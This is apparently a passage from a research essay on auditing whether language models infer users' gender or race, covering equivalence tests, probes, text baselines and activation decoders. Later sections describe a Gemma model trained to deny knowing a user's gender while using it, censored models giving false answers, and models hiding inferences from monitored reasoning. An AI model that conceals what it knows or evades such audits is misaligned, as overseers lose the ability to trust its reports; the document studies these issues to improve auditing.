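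A suggestion of nursing is no violation by itself, because it suits some users of either gender. What matters is whether one group gets it more often. Two measured rates will almost never be exactly equal, so the auditor chooses a margin, δ, and tries to show that the true difference is smaller. An equivalence test does this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A model whose true difference is at the margin or beyond it then has at most a 5% chance of passing. If both rates really equal p and the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing it, each group needs about

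n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

answers, where 1.645 and 1.282 are cut-offs of the normal distribution for the 5% level and the 80% chance. For rates near 50% and a margin of 2 points, that is 0.5 × 8.57 / 0.0004, or roughly 10,700.

| Margin | True difference | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | None | 1,700 |
| 2 points | None | 10,700 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 31,000 |
| 1 point | None | 42,800 |

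A model with a true gap of 1 point is within the 2-point margin, but proving this takes almost three times as many answers as for a model with no gap. The choice of margin is a policy decision rather than a statistical one. The figures hold only if the answers are independent and the prompts are a broad sample. Sending one pair of prompts 10,700 times measures the gap precisely for that pair but gives almost no information about other pairs.

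Many studies report only that they found "no significant difference", which is a much weaker result. With 200 answers per group, nursing could come up in 54% of answers to netball players and 46% of answers to rugby players, and the 8-point gap would not be significant in a standard test. The data would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from 2 points in the other direction to 18 points in this one. Such a test would miss a true gap of 5 points about five times in six. An operator could therefore improve its chances of passing by collecting fewer answers, whereas a small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

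### Names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues applied the test to real requests, drawing on 1.1 million first messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024. They had OpenAI's models answer the messages as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name typical of one of four racial groups. They used only first messages because a different first reply could change what the user writes next.

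One of their measures was based on how often a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype, such as nursing for Mary and medicine for John. Such pairs sometimes occur by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed pairs (medicine for Mary and nursing for John). If both names got each answer half the time, a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped and a quarter reversed, giving a net score of zero.

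The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random English chats but higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on requests to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in the quality of answers. Human raters largely agreed with the GPT-4o judge about gender, with a correlation of 0.86. They agreed much less about answers to users with Hispanic and white names, with a correlation of 0.34, so the racial results are less reliable.

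These rates are low, but the cue is weak. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats at the time, and swapping the name doesn't change the user's topics or writing style, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. Results can also depend on a single word. When a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, ChatGPT's mix of answers differed between a female and a male name. Changing "5" to "some" made the difference disappear.

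Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were 3 to 12 times rarer after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. In later work, Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between answers to different demographic versions of a prompt. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Further training can change the result, so an auditor has to repeat the test for each new version of a model.

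### Dialect as a cue

Comparisons of matched users can give different results when the user's group is signaled by cues other than names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) started from 501 requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which race and gender should make no difference. They expanded these into 14.8 million prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts signaled the user's group through a first name, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. For race, they also rewrote requests in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

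In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, one cue raised the outcome for Black users relative to white users and another lowered it, by more than sampling error could explain. An audit using a single cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Dialect differed from the majority most often. An auditor who tested only names would have missed these differences between cues, and a longer list of names would not have helped, since three largely separate lists gave almost identical results.

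A model's answers can differ between dialects without the model estimating the user's race. OLMo2's answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models, yet when the researchers asked it to name the user's race, it never inferred from AAVE that the user was Black. A model may hold an estimate that it doesn't report, but the result suggests that the wording itself affected the answers. By contrast, GPT-5.2's salary recommendation varied more with the race the model named than with the race the prompt signaled, by about $1,240 compared with about $240 in a regression that included both. This is a correlation, but an auditor would expect it if the model's own guess affected the recommendation.

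Stating a user's attribute is a poor substitute for implying it through cues. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two methods in over 24,000 answers from two open models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the request was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves, so real speakers might get different results. Still, GPT-5 showed a similar contrast when it refused to give career advice "as a woman" but gave different advice depending on the user's sport. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found covert effects of dialect in ten models, which associated AAVE with more negative housing-related adjectives than the same content in standard American English.

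### Topics and demographic groups

Real users also differ in what they talk about. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their demographics, and added a question about medicine, law, politics, benefits or salary to the end of each. In some of these fields, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions significantly differently for Black and white users, or for women and men.

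This may be less alarming than it sounds. For medicine and law, the researchers picked the questions on which the models were least certain, so small influences could easily show up. With thousands of conversations behind each question, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* largely repeated the experiment on three open models, added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset, and measured how large the gaps were. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged $342 and was at most $883. On the other subjects, the models answered at most two questions in 50 differently. But recommended salaries could differ by $20,000 between two individual conversations.

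The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a stronger open model, to guess seven attributes from 7,481 of the original conversations. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which here is close to the percentage of correct guesses.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
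| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common category only for English proficiency and gender. It had only a single conversation to work from, which gave it far less information than the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected would give a model. Kimi was also not one of the three models whose advice the researchers compared, so its failures are only indirect evidence of what those models inferred.

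The topic of a conversation predicted the salary recommendation better than the user's demographics did. Users who discussed luxury travel tended to receive higher recommendations, and those who discussed budgets or job hunting tended to receive lower ones. Younger users discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures. When two users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's recommendations to them differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,508 if they did not. When the topics differed, the average difference was about $1,680 in both cases. However, adding topic to the statistical model reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 15%, so topic is at best a partial proxy for demographic group.

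### What a difference or a match establishes

If a model suggests nursing to netball players more often than to rugby players, it may be reacting to the sport itself rather than to an estimate of gender. Such a reaction can be sensible, such as suggesting netball coaching, or arbitrary, such as suggesting a lower salary to a netball player who is job hunting. Neither breaks a ban on using inferred gender unless the model uses an estimate of gender, but an arbitrary reaction to netball could still put women at a disadvantage.

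An auditor without access to the model's internals can narrow down the cause by testing many sports. If suggestions of nursing rise with the share of women who play, across both team and individual sports, the content of any one sport is a less likely explanation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six kinds of cue and offers a template for extending the test beyond hobbies. The auditor can also add "male" to the netball note. If the suggestions then drop to the level for rugby players, gender was probably responsible; otherwise, the sport probably was. But stating a gender can itself trigger refusals, so proof still requires intervening inside the model.

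Matching answers are also ambiguous. A model might form a confident estimate of each player's gender but give both the same advice because the question gave it no reason to use the estimate. It might use the estimate if asked for a salary figure or a story. The match therefore supports "not used" only for the questions tested, and it leaves "not represented" open. It is not evidence for "not recoverable", because the note still contains the word "netball". If the scorer also checks for explicit mentions of gender, the same answers can be evidence for "not stated" in the answers themselves, but not in stored notes or hidden reasoning.

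A model can also pass overall while failing on particular tasks. A 10-point gap on a task that makes up 1% of conversations adds only 0.1 points to the average, well within a 2-point margin. Testing each of the 66 common tasks in OpenAI's study separately would reveal the gap, but each test would need enough answers that a model with no gap has a good chance of passing all 66. For an 80% chance, with rates near 50%, the auditor would need about 26,000 answers per group for each task, or about 3.5 million answers for one attribute and one cue. Collecting that many one-word answers is manageable, as Tonneau and colleagues' 14.8 million prompts show, but scoring that many pages of career advice would be expensive.

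The result also holds only for the system the auditor tested. Tonneau and colleagues warn that a model accessed through a developer's interface may behave differently in the consumer app, where the operator adds instructions and filters. With enough answers from the app, an operator could reasonably claim that swapping the sports and names tested changes the rate of nursing suggestions by less than 2 percentage points when the user's first message is in English and about careers.

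## Reading the attribute from the model's activations

Matching answers leave the claim "not represented" open. Testing it requires white-box access to the activations, and the usual tool is a probe.

### Training a probe

To probe for gender, an auditor collects, say, 2,400 conversations with users whose gender is known. The auditor runs each conversation through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, an older open model from Meta, these activations are 5,120 numbers per conversation. The last token of the user's message is a natural choice because by then the model has read the whole message and is about to answer.

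The auditor then fits a classifier to these numbers. The simplest common kind, a logistic probe, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w·h + b

Here w·h is the sum of the activations h, each multiplied by its weight in w, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the user is a woman. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the women and low for the men. The auditor then tests the probe on conversations left out of training, perhaps 480 of the 2,400.

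The score on the other 1,920 conversations is no evidence that the activations encode gender, because a probe with 5,120 weights can almost always fit 1,920 examples perfectly, even if the auditor assigned the genders at random.

Nobody knows in advance which layer an estimate would form in, so the auditor repeats the procedure at every layer. If they report the best layer's score, they should choose the layer using one set of conversations and score it on another. Otherwise the result will be slightly too high, because the highest of 40 scores is partly due to chance.

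### Why a high score can mislead

A probe can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a paper about grammar. To adapt it to a gender probe, the auditor could randomly assign each hobby to group A or group B, so that netball is always A and chess always B, and train a second probe to predict the group. The model cannot have learned these groups, because the auditor just made them up. If the second probe does well on new conversations, it must have memorized which hobby belongs to which group, and the gender probe could likewise have memorized which hobbies go with which gender.

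Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A gender probe that scores 0.94 has a selectivity of 0.39 if the control probe scores 0.55, but only 0.04 if it scores 0.90. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for labeling parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

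The control matches the real task imperfectly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, because the task gives each word one fixed label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The same objection applies to hobbies, since the control would always put netball in group A, although not every netball player is a woman.

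High selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but a bigger problem remains, because the representation may encode only the words "as a woman", carried along from the user's message. To rule that out, the auditor needs a baseline that uses only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a strict rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a constant guess of the most common answer and a classifier trained on word counts from the text.

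Another possible baseline is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained the same probes on 100 copies of a model with random weights. A random network still passes on its input in scrambled form, so a probe can often read a good deal from it. In one test, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. In another, where the probes predicted the locations of places, those on the final layers did clearly better, so a real effect can survive this comparison.

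### Four user attributes in Llama-2-Chat

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to show users what a chatbot had concluded about them. They could not find suitable labeled conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. Each user had an assigned age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. For a male user, the instructions included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

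After the user's last message, Chen and colleagues added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is", as if the chatbot had begun to say it, and trained logistic probes on the activations at its last token. They called these reading probes. They also trained control probes at the end of the user's message, without the extra sentence, for use in changing the model's answers. (These have nothing to do with control tasks.)

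The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

Two years later, Garg (2026) supplied the missing text baseline in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters.

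| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Text baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Counting words in the text predicts the attribute about as well as reading the model's activations. Every reading probe scores within the interval of this text baseline, and every control probe scores below the baseline's own score.

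The rise in accuracy across layers isn't enough to support the original conclusion, because later layers may rearrange the information in the wording so that a linear probe can read it more easily. The extra sentence also prompts the model to work out the attribute, so the reading probes show what the model computes when asked. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused that sentence for its own probes, so the same reservation applies. The control probes are more relevant to a ban because they read the activations at the point where the model would normally start its answer.

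Tests of the labels show how artificial the conversations were. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the users' ages from the conversations, it agreed with the assigned age group 88% of the time, and most of its errors were between neighboring groups such as children and adolescents. Garg's classifier, which used word counts, agreed 98% of the time. Word counts should not reveal a user's real age better than GPT-4 can judge it, so the classifier had probably learned how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat portray children and other age groups. A probe trained on the same labels can learn the same patterns.

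Garg tested this by training the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and testing it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, and he concluded that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the model that produced the conversations. That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status. For gender, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone reached only 0.77, so most of the drop seems to come from gender being harder to infer from those conversations.

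Garg concludes that the probe accuracies can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The imaginary users made their attributes obvious, so a probe would score about 95% whether the model had formed a detailed picture of the user or had only kept the user's words.

### Floor, ceiling and normalized score

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points:

normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

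The floor is the best score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, chosen in advance. For user attributes it is the text baseline. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. Nobody knows it for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. For the gender reading probe, the rounded figures give

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

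Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27, so on this measure the probe recovers about a quarter of what word counts leave unexplained. But the whole gap is only 8 points, so small errors change the score a lot. Moving the floor across its 95% interval changes the score from 0.45 to 0. The 2-point advantage amounts to about ten of the 480 gender conversations that Chen and colleagues held out. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison here.

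The interval also omits some uncertainty about both reference points. The true ceiling is probably below 1, since some conversations don't reveal the user's gender, and a lower ceiling would raise a positive score. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the score. By the data-processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information than the text, so a probe that scores above the floor shows only that the model has used its knowledge or computation to make some of that information easier to read.

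In other cases, probes easily beat the floor. Garg reexamined probes that others had trained on Llama-2's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements compared numbers, and the test statements were translations between Spanish and English. A text classifier trained on the number statements scored 0.49 on the translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97, a normalized score of 0.94. This comparison is informative because wording learned from one set of statements doesn't help classify the other.

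Misleading wording can serve the same purpose. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify the capabilities a request requires, and tested them on 220 requests whose surface wording pointed to the wrong answer. The probes got all three labels right on 60% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text baselines.

By this standard, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results on first names are better evidence of an internal estimate than Chen and colleagues' accuracies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their gender probe only on stated genders, and it could not have learned that Mary is a woman's name from word counts in statements like "I'm a woman." The model must have supplied that link, either by estimating the user's gender or merely by associating the name with women.

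### Why a low score can mislead

An operator who claims that gender is "not represented" in its model will want a probe for gender to fail, and a probe can fail even when the model fully represents it.

Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the attribute y is their product. It is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Neither activation alone says anything about y, but together they determine it. A logistic probe computes z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b and is right when z has the same sign as y. The four equally likely cases are:

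| a₁ | a₂ | y | y × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w₁ + w₂ − b |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ − b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w₁ − w₂ + b |

The last column adds up to zero whatever the weights are. The probe's loss in each case is log₂(1 + e^(−yz)), a curve that bends upward, so the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average yz, which is 0. The loss there is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, the same as from answering 50% every time. Training therefore sets all the weights to zero. Some other weights would put three of the four cases on the correct side, but the error in the fourth would be as large as the other three margins combined. If the auditor gives the probe the product a₁a₂ as a third input, the probe can get all four cases right.

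Something very similar happened with a real model, Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs. In Garg's tests, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74% accuracy. A linear probe reached 99% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A disc's color is the product of two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The first probe failed because of how the auditor had defined the labels, even though the model held nearly all the information needed to predict them.

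More flexible probes partly solve this problem. A small neural network can learn a product, but it can also memorize more, and it may still miss information that the activations contain. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for the intermediate values of calculations in two models. Standard probes scored at most 0.14 in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and small neural networks scored at most 0.17 across both. A method that compared activations between nearly identical prompts scored 0.88 in Qwen.

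A probe can also fail because it was trained on the wrong kind of conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three open models, using prompts with planted cues about the user. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts (F1 averaged across groups) but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. An auditor who trained a probe on role-played users and tested it on real ones could easily mistake a low score for evidence that the model forms no estimates.

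Holmov and colleagues also used unusual labels. They recorded the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, because the model's estimate may be wrong. A ban on inference covers false estimates too, and a probe that read them perfectly would score poorly if the auditor checked it against the users' real gender. The drawback is that asking the question may cause the model to form an estimate.

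Finally, a probe's score can be low because the conversations reveal little. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed for this task. When the data became less informative, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about 80% of the available gap.

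Kimi K2.6 guessed the user's gender correctly from single conversations 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common group. If Kimi's result were the ceiling and the constant guess the floor, a probe with 57% accuracy would have a normalized score of about 0.8, even though its raw accuracy looks weak. An operator could get a reassuringly low raw accuracy by testing on conversations that reveal little about the user, such as ones about spreadsheets.

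### What a pre-registered result could add

Pre-registration means fixing the hypotheses, data and analysis before seeing the results. An auditor has many choices, including the layer, the token, the type of probe and the baseline, and an operator hoping for a pass could keep trying combinations until one failed to find gender. The choice of baseline alone can change the conclusion. For Othello-GPT's black and white discs, the same nonlinear probe got a normalized score of 0.72 against a baseline that used the square and the move number, but 0.45 against one that also used who had placed each disc. Garg therefore recommends stating the comparison before looking at any probe scores.

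*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a failed probe establishes little, even when the procedure is strict. Sion looked for signs that a language model represents the routes it did not choose in simple symbolic environments. He fixed the criterion in advance and ran the probe once on sealed test data. The probe got both members of a pair right in 2% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Sion concludes only that this probe failed on these cases.

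In a follow-up, he ran positive controls to check that the probe could detect things he knew were present. The controls passed, and the probe still scored 0.521, where chance is 0.5. Even so, he does not claim the representation is absent.

Anyone who probes matched conversations also risks setting the chance level too low, as Sion did at first. He put the chance of guessing both members of a pair correctly at 25%, as for two coin tosses. But the correct answer switched between the members of each pair, so a guesser who always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time. He found the error in simulations and changed the test before collecting the new data.

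In a useful pre-registered test for the netball player, an auditor would read the activations at the end of the user's message and at several points in the answer, across all layers, with both linear and nonlinear probes. The auditor would compare a classifier given only word counts with one given word counts and activations, on conversations containing cues that word counts handle badly. For positive controls, the auditor could use a version of the model deliberately trained to estimate gender from hobbies. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a pre-registered study of transcription software, includes an audit to confirm that the planned change took place. An auditor using probes could similarly check that the saved activations came from the intended layer and token.

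The auditor would also need an equivalence margin, as with matched users. Suppose exactly one of the two classifiers is right in 10% of conversations, and the two are equally accurate overall. The auditor then needs about 2,100 held-out conversations (0.1 × 8.57 / 0.0004) for an 80% chance of showing that the activations add less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Smaller samples support only wider margins. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), for example, 167 pairs were enough to show equivalence within 10 points but not within 7.5.

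If the model passed, the operator could claim that the tested probes add less than 2 points to how well word counts predict gender, for that version of the model and that kind of conversation. This would support "not represented", because it would make it unlikely that the model holds a strong, easily read estimate of gender under those conditions. The model could still store an estimate in a form those probes cannot read, or form one only in response to a different question. The result would not support "not recoverable", because word counts alone may predict gender well.

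A clear fail is easier to interpret. If a probe can read gender from the activations much better than a strong text baseline can predict it, when nobody has asked about gender, the model has very probably done part of the inference. But as Yan and colleagues point out, a probe shows only that an attribute can be decoded. Finding out whether it affects the careers advice requires changing the activations.

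## Questioning the model and translating its activations into words

Asking an assistant "what is my gender?" takes a few seconds, whereas probing requires labeled conversations, access to activations and a fair amount of statistics. If the assistant tells the netball player that they are probably a woman, it has made the inference, although perhaps only because they asked. If it answers that it has no way of knowing, it may have no estimate, or it may have one that a developer has trained it to deny.

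A model's denial that it has an estimate is weaker evidence the more often a model with an estimate would also deny having one. Suppose an auditor thinks the assistant is equally likely to have an estimate or not. If a model with an estimate admits it 80% of the time, and a model without one always denies having one, a denial lowers the probability of an estimate from 50% to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If training has raised the first model's denial rate from 20% to 99%, a denial lowers the probability only to 0.99/1.99, or about 49.7%.

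### A model trained to deny what it knows

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a model that behaves this way. They further trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender, female in one version of the model and male in the other. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. No example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers.

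To check that the retrained Gemma had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on that gender. The original Gemma did about as well as chance. The retrained model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender. Yet when a user asked the retrained model what their gender was, "just between us", it replied that it had no information about their gender.

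The researchers then compared ways of uncovering the secret. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, served as the auditor. In each trial it saw one question, one answer and whatever the technique had turned up, then guessed "male" or "female". When the question asked for the gender outright, the best techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time and needed no access to activations. They had the audited model continue a text that someone else had begun instead of answering a question, and its trained denial mostly did not carry over there.

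Techniques that translated the activations into words also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the relevant information, so the gender was present in the activations during only some of the refusals. An auditor who asks about gender and reads the activations while the model refuses could therefore miss an estimate that the model uses elsewhere. It makes more sense to read them while the model answers a question where gender is relevant, such as one about careers. On ordinary questions of that kind, information from the activations generally raised the auditor's success rate, while the same kind of information from the original Gemma's activations did not.

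A real audit would be harder. The auditor model only had to choose between two genders, so guessing would have been right half the time. It never had to determine whether the audited model had estimated the user's gender at all. A model that has made no estimate will still produce a word when it continues a text about the user's gender, and an auditor who relies on that word alone would wrongly conclude that the model had inferred it. To guard against this, the auditor could use the same technique on conversations with the netball note, a rugby note and no note, and compare the results. If "woman" comes up more often with the netball note, the model can infer gender from the note, though it may have done so only to complete the text.

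Gemma's secret also came from training and was the same for every user, whereas an estimate about the netball player would have to form from one line of text and might be different for the next user. Training on a few hundred examples can also leave unnatural traces. In an earlier draft, reading the activations worked unrealistically well on another of the researchers' models, which was hiding a secret word. That was before they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

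*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids that problem by studying models whose developers suppressed knowledge during normal training. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently learned the facts. Several techniques made truthful answers more common, including on much larger models, but none removed all the false ones. When the researchers had a censored model classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A model's account of itself can thus be useful evidence even when its first answer is false. But the models learned these historical facts before anyone suppressed them, and a guess about a user has no fixed, previously learned version to recover.

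### Decoders that answer questions about activations

In this research, a decoder is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. The approach goes back to LatentQA, a 2024 method. The decoder's input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The software replaces the placeholders' activations with those of the model under study. Training adjusts the decoder to answer correctly.

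It is hard to know which answers are right, since nobody can look up a model's estimate of a user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research lab Transluce used the model's behavior to label the right answers, and they call the result a "revealed belief". If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. A second model read such responses and judged what the first model had assumed about the user.

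For training, the researchers wrote prompts that revealed one of 80 attributes to Llama 3.1 and followed them with a question whose answer depended on it. They kept only the cases in which Llama's answer fitted the attribute, about 79,000 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 110,000 for the one with 70 billion. Training then maximized the average of

log p(r | q, h)

where h stands for Llama's activations on the user's message, q for a question about the user and r for the answer that matches the revealed belief. Six attributes, including gender, age and religion, stayed out of the main training set, to test whether the decoder could handle attributes it had not seen.

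On real conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which users report their own demographics, the decoder for the smaller Llama identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when Llama was asked directly. The decoder's answer matched Llama's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. A probe trained on users' actual genders predicted that belief less well than the decoder did.

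For the larger Llama, the decoder's accuracy on gender was 0.47. Asking the model directly gave 0.26 when it could answer freely and 0.06 when it had to choose from a list. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, which is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. The decoder's score is also no better than random guessing between "man" and "woman" if the two are about equally common. The direct scores are so far below that level that the model was presumably avoiding both words, as a developer might have trained it to.

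Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure. When the researchers asked the models to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two requests that worked for gender on the smaller Llama, one for a made-up encyclopedia entry and one for an obituary, and none for the larger model or for other attributes. An auditor who used career advice to reveal a belief would likewise have to check that the model didn't make the same assumption about everyone.

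### Whose inference the decoder reports

A decoder has as much general knowledge as any other language model. If the activations contain only the word "netball", the decoder can recover the word and answer "female" because most netball players are women. The decoder would then have made the inference itself, and the model under study might never have made it. A probe has the same weakness, but a decoder is much better at filling in missing steps.

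The obvious check is to train a copy of the decoder to answer from text and give it the conversation. If the copy does equally well, the decoder's accuracy is no evidence that the model contains an estimate. Checking whether the decoder repeats the model's mistakes is of limited help, because Transluce's decoder starts with the same weights as the model it studies and would probably make many of the same mistakes if it drew its own conclusions from the cues. The 73% agreement with Llama's revealed beliefs could therefore arise whether the decoder is reading Llama's estimate or making its own.

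A stronger test changes the model's estimate while leaving the cue in place. Choi and colleagues found neurons (individual units of the network) in Llama that influenced which country it assigned to a user. They then raised the activity of the neurons for France while Llama read other messages. One of their sample messages mentions a daily bowl of kimchi stew, so a decoder that simply picked up "kimchi" would keep answering "South Korea". In these tests, the decoder's answer tracked Llama's own fairly closely as it moved towards France, although nobody had trained the decoder on such changes. This is good evidence that the decoder can detect an estimate that researchers have planted, but weaker evidence that its ordinary answers depend on Llama's estimates. The neurons also covered only three countries.

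Another experiment suggests that a decoder can be accurate while relying largely on activations that the model itself does not use in the same way. Choi and colleagues adjusted Llama's activations until the decoder changed its answer about the user, for example from "female" to "male", and checked whether Llama's behavior changed too. The behavior changed when the decoder read all of Llama's layers, but changed much less when the decoder read a single middle layer, even though the two decoders had been about equally accurate.

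*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), also from Transluce, describes a system designed to make the answers easier to check. An encoder sits between the model and the decoder. For each token, it reduces the activations to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder sees only those. The researchers first trained the two parts together on web text. Llama read a passage, the encoder compressed the activations from 16 tokens in the middle, and the decoder learned to predict the 16 tokens that followed. After 72 million tokens, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes. On the two held-out attributes, gender and age, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that saw the full activations.

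This method lets an auditor trace an answer to the concepts behind it. If the decoder outputs "female" and the active concepts concern women, the information was probably represented fairly directly in the activations. If they concern only ball sports, the decoder itself made the link to gender. In practice, the traces are less clear. In one example, where the instructions identified the user as a woman, the active concepts included words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In a matching example about a man, the relevant concepts were the names Jeff and Luis. Another model writes the descriptions of the concepts, and an auditor has to decide whether "the name 'Luis'" counts as an estimate of gender.

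Both examples show the model retaining a fact that the prompt had revealed, the user's sex, rather than inferring it. The encoder is also little more than a set of probes, so an active concept about women needs the same comparison with a text baseline.

### Written reasoning

A guess such as "the user is probably female" in an assistant's hidden reasoning contradicts the "not stated" claim. Since the netball player never disclosed their gender, the guess also shows that the model inferred gender from cues, but it doesn't show that the inference affected the career advice.

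The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, because a model can take intermediate steps without writing them down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It wrote only the answer, 49, but the researchers could read the intermediate results, 21 and then 42, from its activations. Inferring gender from a sport takes fewer steps, so a model may do that without writing it down too.

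Enforcing a ban could make written reasoning less informative. If an operator penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions the user's gender, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not inferring gender or by inferring it and not writing it down. Cywiński and colleagues trained a Gemma model to use a fact while denying that it had the information, which shows that training can stop a model from disclosing a fact without stopping it from using that fact.

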